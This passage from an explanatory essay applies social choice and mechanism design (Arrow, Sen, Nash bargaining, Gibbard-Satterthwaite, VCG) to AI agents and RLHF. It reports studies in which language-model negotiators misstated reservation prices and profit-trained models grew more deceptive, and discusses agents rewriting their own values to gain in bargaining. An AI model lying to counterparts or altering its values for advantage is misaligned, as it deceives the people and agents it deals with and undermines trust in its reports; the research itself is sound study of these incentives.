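When the margins in the cycle differ, the maximal lottery gives the options different probabilities. Suppose four agents have A's ranking, three have B's and two have C's. X beats Y by 3 votes, Y beats Z by 5, and Z beats X by 1. The lottery then picks X with probability 5/9, Y with 1/9 and Z with 3/9. For example, a player who uses this lottery against an opponent who names Y wins by 3 votes with probability 5/9 and loses by 5 with probability 3/9, so the expected margin is zero.

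In the five-voter example, the maximal lottery selects Y whether or not Z is on the ballot. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies the main conditions of Arrow's theorem when those conditions are adapted to lotteries.

The agents have to commit to the result of the draw, because if it selects X, B and C still prefer Z and would win another vote. When there is a majority winner, the lottery gives the minority no chance.

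### Would utilities help?

Agents could report utilities instead of rankings, so that the group could take account of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Sen proved in 1970 that this isn't enough unless utilities can be compared between agents. His *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (2017) covers this in a chapter on bargains and social welfare functions.

Each agent's zero and unit are again arbitrary, so we can rescale utilities of 10 for X and 4 for Y into any two numbers, as long as the number for X is still higher. Independence requires the group to rank X and Y using only the agents' utilities for those two options. If the group can't compare one agent's numbers with another's, it can use only how each agent ranks X and Y, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

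Different welfare functions need different interpersonal comparisons. The table shows what happens to the sum and the minimum when we change B's scale but not A's.

| Utilities for X and Y | Higher sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 and 4; B: 3 and 5 | X (13 against 9) | Y (4 against 3) |
| Same, with 10 added to B's: 13 and 15 | X (23 against 19) | X (10 against 4) |
| Same, with B's multiplied by 10: 30 and 50 | Y (54 against 40) | X (10 against 4) |

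Changing B's zero point doesn't affect which option has the higher sum, because it changes both options' totals equally. Changing B's unit can, so anyone who uses the sum must be able to compare the size of A's gains with the size of B's. Anyone who uses the minimum must judge which agent is worse off, but not by how much, because applying the same increasing function to both agents' utilities never changes which option has the higher minimum.

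An arbitrator might therefore be able to use only one of these rules. If it knows that A would gain more from extra time than B but can't tell which is worse off overall, it can use the sum. If it knows that B is worse off in every case but can't measure anyone's gains, it can use the minimum.

Grades such as "good", "fair" and "bad" require a similar judgement. With an odd number of agents, ranking the options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. The grades for X and Y stay the same when other options appear, whereas Borda scores can change. But the agents must mean the same thing by "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if their standards may differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

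### Why bargaining escapes

Nash's solution seems to do what Sen's theorem forbids. It uses utilities without comparing them between agents, and the product of the agents' gains ranks every outcome that both prefer to disagreement, without cycles or a dictator. It also satisfies a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this differs from Arrow's condition of the same name.

Under Nash's condition, removing options that the agents didn't choose must not change their choice. Arrow's condition is instead about changes in preferences. If no agent's preference between X and Y changes, the group's ranking of the two must not change either, even if the agents' preferences about other options do.

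A rule can satisfy either condition without the other. In the five-voter example, X won under Borda's rule. Suppose Z then becomes unavailable. If the agents recount without Z, Y wins although X is still available, which violates Nash's condition. The recount satisfies the original version of Arrow's condition, under which the choice may depend only on the agents' rankings of the available options. If the agents keep the old scores, X still wins, as Nash's condition requires. But the old scores depend on how the agents ranked Z, which violates Arrow's condition.

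Arrow may have contributed to the confusion. He illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the voting. The death removes an option but needn't change anyone's preferences. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken one condition for another, though others disagree.

Nash's solution violates Arrow's condition because its ranking of two outcomes also depends on a third, the disagreement point. Suppose one division of the machine gives A 0.75 and another gives A 0.6. If both agents get 0 without a deal, the products of their gains are 0.375 and 0.379, so the second division ranks higher. If A can rent time worth 0.3 elsewhere, the products are 0.225 and 0.190, so the first ranks higher. A prefers the first division and B the second in both cases, so the ranking reverses only because A's fallback has changed.

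The disagreement point also explains how the product can use intensities without comparing them between agents. We can rescale an agent's utilities for two outcomes into any other pair of numbers in the same order, but if we measure its gains from a third outcome, their ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit we use. When A has no fallback, its gain from 0.75 is 1.25 times its gain from 0.6. B's gain from the first division is 0.79 times its gain from the second. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.99, which is below 1, so the second division ranks higher.

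Agents can bargain only when they know what will happen if they don't agree. If the machine must run X, Y or Z tonight and nobody has said what happens in a deadlock, the agents have no disagreement point to bargain from.

### Control over one's own affairs

Agents would probably be less willing to give up unanimity than any of Arrow's other conditions. But Sen showed in 1970 that unanimity can conflict with letting agents decide even a few matters for themselves. In his example, two men called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

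| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

If Lewd may decide whether he reads the book, the group should rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". If Prude has the same right, the group should rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by unanimity the group should rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle.

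Sen's general theorem is that a voting rule will sometimes produce a cycle if it must work for all combinations of rankings, respect unanimous preferences and let at least two agents each decide between at least one pair of options. The proof doesn't use independence, so the escapes that drop that condition don't work here. Reporting utilities doesn't help either, because the men's preferences and rights create the conflict however strong those preferences are.

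The two men could resolve the conflict by trading their rights. If each decides for himself whether to read the book, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, so Prude could agree to read it in return for Lewd's promise not to. Their rights then determine only what happens if they fail to agree (the disagreement point), and the trade is an ordinary bargain.

Like other bargains, this one needs enforcement, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it either. Someone would have to check what Prude does in private, which is the kind of intrusion that a right to choose one's own reading is supposed to prevent. People who think such rights shouldn't be traded will reject the bargain even if both men want it.

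Other critics object to how Sen describes rights. In his theorem, a right is the power to fix part of the group's ranking. We could instead treat it as the freedom to choose one's own action, with the outcome depending on what everyone does. On that view, Lewd and Prude can both exercise their rights without contradiction. Both would still prefer a different outcome to the one they get, so they have a reason to trade.

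The paradox would also disappear if each man cared only about his own reading. Economists call Lewd's and Prude's preferences "meddlesome", and some have proposed guaranteeing rights only when preferences are more tolerant. That proposal is little help to agents with goals for the whole world. The paperclip and staple maximisers in Dai's example each care what happens to all the matter within reach, including whatever the other controls. Giving each authority over its own territory would provide a starting point for bargaining, but each would still care what the other did in its territory.

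## Will agents report their values truthfully?

Every rule so far, from Nash's solution to Borda's points, requires information about what the agents want, and usually only the agents can supply it. An agent that knows how the rule works may do better by lying about what it wants.

When A and B divide the machine under Nash's solution, B can gain by misreporting its utility. B's utility is the square root of its share, and honest reports give it a third of the time. If B claims that its utility equals its share, as A's does, the rule gives each of them half. B's true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707, and A's falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

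### Lying in a bargain

B lies only about its attitude to risk, so A can't expose the lie by watching which divisions B prefers. Crawford and Varian (1979) analysed such lies in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, and Kıbrıs (2002) reports the result in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*. If agents may not claim to love risk, each does best under Nash's rule by claiming to be as little averse to risk as its known ranking allows, whatever the other agent claims. A single good is then split equally.

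B wouldn't gain from claiming to love risk either, as long as the agents can use lotteries. If B made that claim, Nash's rule would prescribe a coin toss for the whole machine, which is worth only 0.5 to the real B.

Lies can do more damage when there are several things to divide. C and D each gave their preferred resource a weight of 0.8. When both are honest, C gets all the processor time and D gets all the memory, so each has a utility of 0.8. If C instead claims weights of 0.25 on time and 0.75 on memory, Nash's solution gives C all the time and a third of the memory, because C seems to be making a sacrifice by taking time. C's true utility rises to 0.867 and D's falls to 0.533. But D can lie in the same way, by claiming weights of 0.75 on time and 0.25 on memory. If both lie, C gets all the memory and D gets all the time, so each has a true utility of 0.2.

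Agents can reach better outcomes even when they lie. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied a game in which two agents choose what utility functions to declare, for a class of solutions that includes Nash's and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He found that if the agents could reach a division by trading at market prices from equal budgets, that division is also an equilibrium outcome of the lying game. For C and D, that division is the honest outcome of 0.8 each. But as Kıbrıs points out, when agents' rankings are private, no single declaration is best whatever the other agent declares. C and D therefore each have to guess what the other will declare, and they may guess wrong.

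An agent that can claim any preferences and knows its honest partner's utility function can do much better than B did. *Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem* points out that such a liar can obtain any outcome that the rule would choose for some possible partner. For example, B could claim that its job needs exactly 90% of the machine and that any other division would be far worse than no deal. Nash's solution would then give B 90%. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argues that liars can still exploit a rule that calculates its disagreement point from the declared utilities.

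The first of these posts suggests that the only bargaining rules under which agents can't gain by lying are variants of picking an agent at random and letting it decide. For A and B, that means the same coin toss for the whole machine.

### Lying in a vote

Voters have similar opportunities. Suppose five agents choose one of three jobs by plurality rule, with ties broken alphabetically.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
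|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 1 | Z | Y | X |

X and Y have two votes each, and X wins the tie-break. The agent that wants Z likes X least. If it puts Y first instead, Y wins by three votes to two.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) calls a voting rule manipulable if, for at least one combination of rankings, some voter can get a result it prefers by misreporting. A rule that nobody can manipulate is strategy-proof. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three options can win, it is either manipulable or a dictatorship.

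We can derive this from Arrow's theorem. Suppose one agent changes its ballot under a strategy-proof rule, and the winner changes from X to Y. The old ballot must rank X above Y, or an agent with those preferences would gain by submitting the new one. The new ballot must rank Y above X for the same reason. An option therefore keeps winning as long as no other option overtakes it on any ballot.

We can use such a rule to build a group ranking. To compare X and Y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each agent's order between them, and see which one wins. Reordering the options below them can't change the winner, so the comparison depends only on how each agent ranks X against Y, as Arrow's independence condition requires. The comparisons also can't form a cycle. If X wins when X, Y and Z fill the top three places on every ballot, it still wins when Y or Z drops to third place, so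 it beats both of them. Each of these options wins for some ballots, so it must also win when everyone puts it first. This means that if every agent prefers X to Y, the group ranking does too, which is Arrow's unanimity condition. By Arrow's theorem, one agent dictates all the comparisons, and its favourite must always win. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves the result directly, using decisive groups similar to those in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

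*The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009) notes that the theorem has real exceptions. One is a majority vote between two options, where nobody has a reason to lie because voting against one's favourite can only help the other option. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, sets out Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which makes majority voting the natural choice in that case. With an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats voters and options alike, and never drops a winner that gains support.

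Agents can also vote honestly when their preferences are single-peaked. In the maintenance vote, which the 3-hour closure won, the agent that wants 6 hours can't lengthen the closure by asking for 8, and it would shorten the closure by asking for less than 3.

Random choice helps less. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), Gibbard extended the theorem to lotteries in 1977. Every strategy-proof rule that uses a lottery is a lottery over rules in which either one voter's ballot decides the result or only two options can win. If the rule is also Pareto efficient, it picks a dictator at random. The maximal lotteries from the previous section don't have this form, so agents can sometimes manipulate them. Picking a dictator at random also rules out any compromise that no agent ranks first. If one agent ranks the jobs X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X, the rule never picks Y, even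 if both value it at 0.9 on a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best.

Agents may also report truthfully because they can't work out which lie to tell. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) shows that finding a successful lie can be computationally hard even under rules that make it easy to find the winner. But a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in most others, and with three options, an agent that knows the other ballots only has to try the six possible rankings. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that if voters' rankings are random, even a random lie by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of succeeding, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly always picks from the same two options. Not knowing the other ballots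 is probably a greater obstacle. The agent that wanted Z gained by lying only because X and Y were tied, and if Z had been in contention, the same lie could have made Z lose.

### Paying for honesty

If agents can pay money, a rule can charge them for the effects of their reports. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, work this way. Each agent reports how much every option is worth to it. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the amount by which its presence lowers the total for the others.

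Suppose the agents in Condorcet's cycle value the three jobs as follows, in dollars.

| Agent | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 50 | 30 |

Y has the highest total. Without B, A and C would have chosen X, which is worth $45 to them, while Y is worth only $20. B therefore pays the $25 difference and ends up $5 ahead. A and C pay nothing, because their reports don't make the others worse off.

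A would prefer X, and it could make X win by claiming that X is worth 40. It would then pay $15, because the others get 15 from X and could have had 30 without A. That leaves A with 15, less than the 20 it gets from being honest. In general, an agent's payoff is its true value for the chosen option, plus the value the others report for that option, minus an amount that its own report can't change. The agent therefore wants the mechanism to choose the option with the highest sum of its true value and the others' reported values, and reporting honestly makes the mechanism choose that option.

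This mechanism for getting honest reports requires all the agents to value money at the same rate, and it counts a poor agent's need only as far as that agent can pay. B's $25 also has to leave the group. If A and C shared it, A could gain by claiming that X is worth 34, which would raise B's payment to $29 without changing the winner. The mechanism also doesn't protect against agents that lie together. If A and C each claim that X is worth 100, X wins and neither pays anything, because X would still have won if either one of them had been absent. This is a serious weakness if the agents are copies of one program or work for the same owner.

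### Trades that private values prevent

When a VCG mechanism arranges a sale, the buyer pays what the good is worth to the seller and the seller receives what it is worth to the buyer, so someone else has to cover the difference. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good, and either could turn out to value it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can then meet four conditions at once: honesty is an equilibrium, neither agent expects a loss, no outside money is used, and the agents trade whenever the buyer values the good more. The result also applies to haggling, because a mechanism could ask for honest reports and then haggle for the agents, with the same outcome.

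Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agents trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, the trades create an average surplus of 1/6. A buyer with a value of 0.6 could pretend that its value is 0.59. To give it no reason to lie, the mechanism must leave it better off than a buyer with a value of 0.59 by at least 0.01 times that second buyer's chance of trading. A buyer's chance of trading equals its value. Adding up these steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value b must expect a gain of at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The seller needs an average gain of 1/6 for the same reason. Together they need 1/3, which is twice the surplus the trades create.

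The agents can reduce this requirement by trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by some minimum gap.

| Minimum gap | Average surplus | Average needed to keep both honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.243 |
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

At a gap of 1/4, both amounts are 9/64. This is the best any mechanism can do without outside money, and it captures about 84% of the full surplus of 1/6. The agents miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable ones.

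They can reach the same result through a simple auction. Both name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 1/12, and the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.9 therefore bids 0.68, while a seller with a value of 0.7 asks for 0.72, so they miss a trade that would have helped both.

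The theorem doesn't apply if the buyer's value is certain to be at least as high as the seller's. If every possible seller would accept $2.10 and every possible buyer would pay it, they can always trade at that price without revealing their values.

### Do language models misreport?

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models negotiate over cheap goods such as rice and soap, using a version of this auction with up to six rounds and free-form messages. Each agent had a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. In some trials it knew the other agent's reservation price, and in others it knew only the range that price came from. GPT-5.2 rated how honest the agents had been about their own reservation prices, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. A score of 2 meant an agent had withheld information without lying.

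When one agent knew both prices and the other knew only its own, the better-informed agent averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 across the five models tested. It mostly made misleading claims and sometimes lied outright. In one trial, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

Lying didn't appear to bring these agents better deals. Game theory predicts that the better-informed agent will get most of the surplus, but in every model it got less than half. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both prices, the seller got 29% of the surplus and the buyer 70%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed agents' opening offers, which moved the price in their favour. The price ranges of buyers and sellers never overlapped, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem didn't apply, and the agents reached a deal in at least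 97.5% of trials in every condition.

Training for profit made lying more serious. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus, with no explicit reward or penalty for deception. As a buyer, it lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus in the condition it had trained on, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, its score fell by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price was higher than the buyer's reservation price. When the model trained against itself, it closed fewer deals, so the two sides together ended up with less than before.

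A single language model scored the agents' honesty, including in its own negotiations, and the agents had no past or future dealings to protect. But the same judge rated the model before and after training, so a quirk of the judge probably doesn't explain the drop in honesty.

Language models behaved quite differently when a mechanism asked for their preferences directly. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested them in simulated job markets and in high-school and nursery admissions. One of the mechanisms was deferred acceptance, in which each applicant applies to its first choice, each position provisionally goes to its highest-ranked applicant, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Applicants can't gain by misreporting their preferences. This is consistent with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because each applicant cares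 only about its own place, not who gets the others.

The models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. But they weren't always more truthful under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism (one in which lying never helps), than under a modified version of deferred acceptance that sometimes rewards lying. This suggests that their honesty doesn't come from working out that lying is useless. They may be following an instruction to state their preferences, in which case training them to seek profit could remove that honesty too.

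### Inspecting the other agent

The limits on honest mechanisms assume that agents can lie about their values. People can rarely prove what something is worth to them, but an AI agent might let others inspect its code, weights or reasoning.

Being able to prove their values is sometimes enough to make agents reveal them. A buyer with a very low value gains by proving it, because the seller will then ask for less. Once such buyers have done so, the seller will suspect that those who prove nothing have higher values, which gives the buyers with the next lowest values a reason to prove theirs, and so on. But an agent may refuse inspection because it would reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war. One has a strong army and could get a better peace offer by letting inspectors see it. But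 the inspectors would also find its weak point, which the other country could then attack. So the strong country refuses, its rival offers too little, and they fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a program that reads the other agents' programs before revealing anything. If every program will disclose its agent's private information and carry out the agreed plan, they all do so. If one won't, the others tell it nothing and punish it. The strong country would then show its army only to a rival whose program ruled out attacking the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such programs can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium. For instance, the buyer and seller with values of 0.9 and 0.7 could reveal them and trade at 0.8. A buyer can't pretend to have a lower value, so the mechanism no longer has to pay it to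 be honest.

The simplest such programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so a difference of one character could prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more robust version that runs the other agents' programs to see what they would do. It occasionally cooperates without checking so that the programs don't simulate one another forever, and a shared random signal makes all copies do this at the same time. A cheat can gain a little from this unchecked cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't support all the agreements that exact matching can.

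These results give an upper limit on what transparency could achieve, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution has the abilities the results require. An agent would have to prove that the code it shows is the code that controls it. Showing that code could also give away the agent's private information before the other side has shown anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that lets out only what both programs agree to reveal. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical.

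A trained network's values and commitments aren't written anywhere that another agent could simply read. Even agents that can read each other's programs may still deceive each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents with this access both cooperated and deceived.

### Changing values before the talks

Even perfect inspection reveals only what an agent values now. Instead of pretending to be indifferent to risk, B could change its own values so that it really is, or build a successor that is. A would inspect the successor, find that its utility really does equal its share of the machine, and agree to an even split. Half the machine would still be worth 0.707 to the original B.

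If the change lasts, the successor would later give up a guaranteed 45% of the machine for a 50% chance of all of it, which the original B would consider a bad trade. B could avoid this by building the successor only for the negotiation, or by arranging for its old values to return afterwards.

If C and D really adopted the false weights they claimed earlier, C's successor would get all the memory and D's would get all the time. Each successor would have a utility of 0.75, but by the original agents' values, the outcome would be no better than when both lied.

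A can remove the incentive by bargaining with the successor as if it still had B's old values, which would again give the successor a third of the machine. To do this, A needs reliable records of B's history as well as its present code. A also has to decide which value changes to ignore, because an agent may change its values for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The arborist and the baker did so when they worked out which part of the orange they wanted, and a rule that ignored every change would prevent them from trading.

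Records don't help if B never had other values. A risk-averse firm could build B to be risk-neutral from the start, because risk-neutral agents get better deals. A would then have to find out what the firm wants, and the firm is much harder to inspect than its program. The firm could also leave B's values unchanged and commit it to refusing anything less than half. B could then be completely honest about its utility function.

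## What happens when one AI system must serve people who disagree?

A firm can choose the values of an agent it builds for itself, but a system with millions of users has to serve people who want different things. Developers commonly train such systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

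The reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. When people disagree about an answer, fitting the model combines their views into that score, so it aggregates preferences as a voting rule does. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method instead treats such disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

The scores are usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if y scores 1 higher than z. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

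*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these scores rank the answers in the same order as Borda's rule. Here, an answer's Borda score is the average probability that a person prefers it to another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a fit that can set each answer's score independently. Mathematicians have repeatedly found versions of this result since Ernst Zermelo studied tournaments in 1929.

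At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers with the highest actual win rates have the highest scores.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use favourite colours for the five-voter example in which Borda's rule overruled a majority. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green, so red beats blue by 7 Borda points to 6. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these preferences gives green a score of 0, blue 1.24 and red 1.55.

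| Pair | Actual share | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer red to blue | 40% | 58% |
| Prefer red to green | 100% | 82% |
| Prefer blue to green | 60% | 78% |

The fit gets every pair wrong but every average right. Red's average win rate, for example, is 70% in both columns.

The next stage of training can magnify a small difference in scores. With the usual penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k × score), where a larger k means a weaker penalty. If the three colours start out equally likely, red gets 51% and blue 38% when k = 1, but red gets about 95% when k = 10.

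A seemingly minor choice in preparing the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the scores. The fitted scores then rank answers by how many of these pairings they win, so blue comes first.

### Paraphrases and unanimous preferences

Standard training, like the Borda count, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the winner can depend on which other options people compare. For a language model, those options depend largely on which answers happen to be sampled, and the same answer can appear in many wordings. Suppose the comparisons include four paraphrases of "blue" that people like equally. Red's average win rate against the other five answers is now 52%, while each version of "blue" has 54%, so blue wins even though nobody's opinion of the colours has changed.

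In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues proposed a remedy that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers closer to it than to any other candidate. Close paraphrases then split one region's weight between them. The researchers prove that adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the scores if people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. If the three colours cover equal shares of the space, red wins again however many paraphrases of "blue" there are. The developer still has to decide which answers count as similar.

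Borda's rule at least respects unanimity, but a real reward model can violate it because the model must also score answers that nobody has compared. It computes these scores from features of the answers, so changing the weight on one feature changes many scores at once. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank an answer above one that everyone prefers.

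Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with a one-person example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Suppose the person values the first of two features at 0.5 per unit and the second at 1. Answer a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01). The answers are therefore worth 0.5, 0 and 0.005 to the person, so c is slightly better than b. Suppose also that the squares of the fitted weights must sum to 1. Separating a from the other two improves the fit far more than separating b from c, so nearly all the weight goes on the first feature, and c scores below b.

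When people disagree, the fit can fail in this way even without an explicit limit on the weights. If two people judge a pair in opposite ways, the fit penalises a large difference in score in either direction, which keeps the weights small.

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network whose weights stay within certain bounds. Their counterexamples need more answers as the degree rises, from 4 at degree 1 to 112 at degree 10. The theorems show that some set of comparisons produces the failure, but they don't show that the failure is common.

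Ge and colleagues restored unanimity by replacing the usual fit with a different voting procedure, while Hollender and Kraiczy keep the fit and change the data. If the compared answers differ by equal amounts and equally often in every direction of the feature space, the fitted weighted sum of features respects unanimity under some further assumptions, even for pairs that nobody compared. It can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. No real dataset is this even, but developers could select or reweight comparisons to come closer.

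Hollender and Kraiczy think this failure matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are a large group of people, who are rarely unanimous. If developers judge answers by such principles, the failure means that one answer can score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

### How much average utility can training lose?

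Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from an answer about the grant and 0 from any other answer. The remaining 80% get 0 from the grant answer and 0.1 from any other. The grant answer then has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other answer. But if users always pick the answer they prefer, the grant answer loses 80% of its comparisons with other answers.

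More data wouldn't help, because the comparisons would look the same if the low-income students cared only slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method limited to such comparisons can always rank answers by average utility. The standard fit ranks them correctly if, roughly, people's tastes vary independently and in the same way for every answer.

People who sometimes pick the worse answer can reveal more, provided they make fewer mistakes when the difference matters more to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that each user picks y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). The user's utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and a larger β means more reliable choices. An alignment method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.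 This definition compares utilities between people, since it puts everyone's utilities on the same scale.

With β = 5, users split almost exactly 50-50 between the grant answer and any other, because the few who want the grant answer nearly always choose it and the rest often choose it by mistake. They also split evenly over every other pair. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can identify the grant answer. With many possible answers, any method will almost certainly choose one worth 0.08 instead of the grant answer, which is worth 0.2, so its distortion is about 2.5.

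Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This is 2.53 for β = 5 and about β/2 when β is large. Without the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number, or 6.4 for β = 5. For large β, the distortion is at least about β. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between chatbots. The top-ranked chatbot could therefore be much less useful to the average user than another on the list.

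With the penalty, RLHF can do far worse. Suppose β = 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons pit a or b against c. Both nearly always lose, but b loses slightly less often because a few users prefer it, so the reward model scores b above a. If the earlier model almost never wrote c, the penalty keeps the trained model from switching to it, and the trained model chooses b over a, although a is worth 500 times as much to the average user.

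This example is extreme because it works only if c appears in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as a or b, although the model hardly ever writes c. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the earlier model. Their result is a good reason to collect comparisons of answers that the model is likely to give.

### Training against a rival

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not score each answer individually. Two models answer the same prompt, and a model of human preferences predicts which answer people would choose. The goal of training is a language model that no rival can beat more than half the time. For a single prompt, and with no penalty in training, the result is a maximal lottery, which always picks the answer that a majority prefers to every alternative, if there is one.

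Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion in their formula, regardless of the comparison data, the earlier model and the size of the penalty. This is because Nash learning at least ties with its rival, even when that rival is the model with the highest average utility, and a model can't tie with that rival if its own average utility is too far below.

Exact duplicates of an answer don't affect the result, though near-duplicates still can. Because the method follows majorities, it gives less weight to broad acceptability, which was red's advantage under Borda's rule. It also doesn't help the low-income students if users reliably pick their preferred answer, because the majority then votes against the grant answer every time.

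### Tests on trained models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the colour example on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each population, they generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons. They then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method in the same family as Nash learning.

| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
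| Same people, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people in a majority cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the last case, RLHF settled on green only by chance. The experiment confirms the theory's predictions about these training methods for one prompt and three one-word answers, but it doesn't show whether real users would prefer the results.

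Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on real judgements. Some raters in their dataset had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless one, but the data given to the models didn't show which criterion a rater had used. The researchers then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often the models scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

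| Judgements used for training | Prefers the harmful answer | Correctly picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

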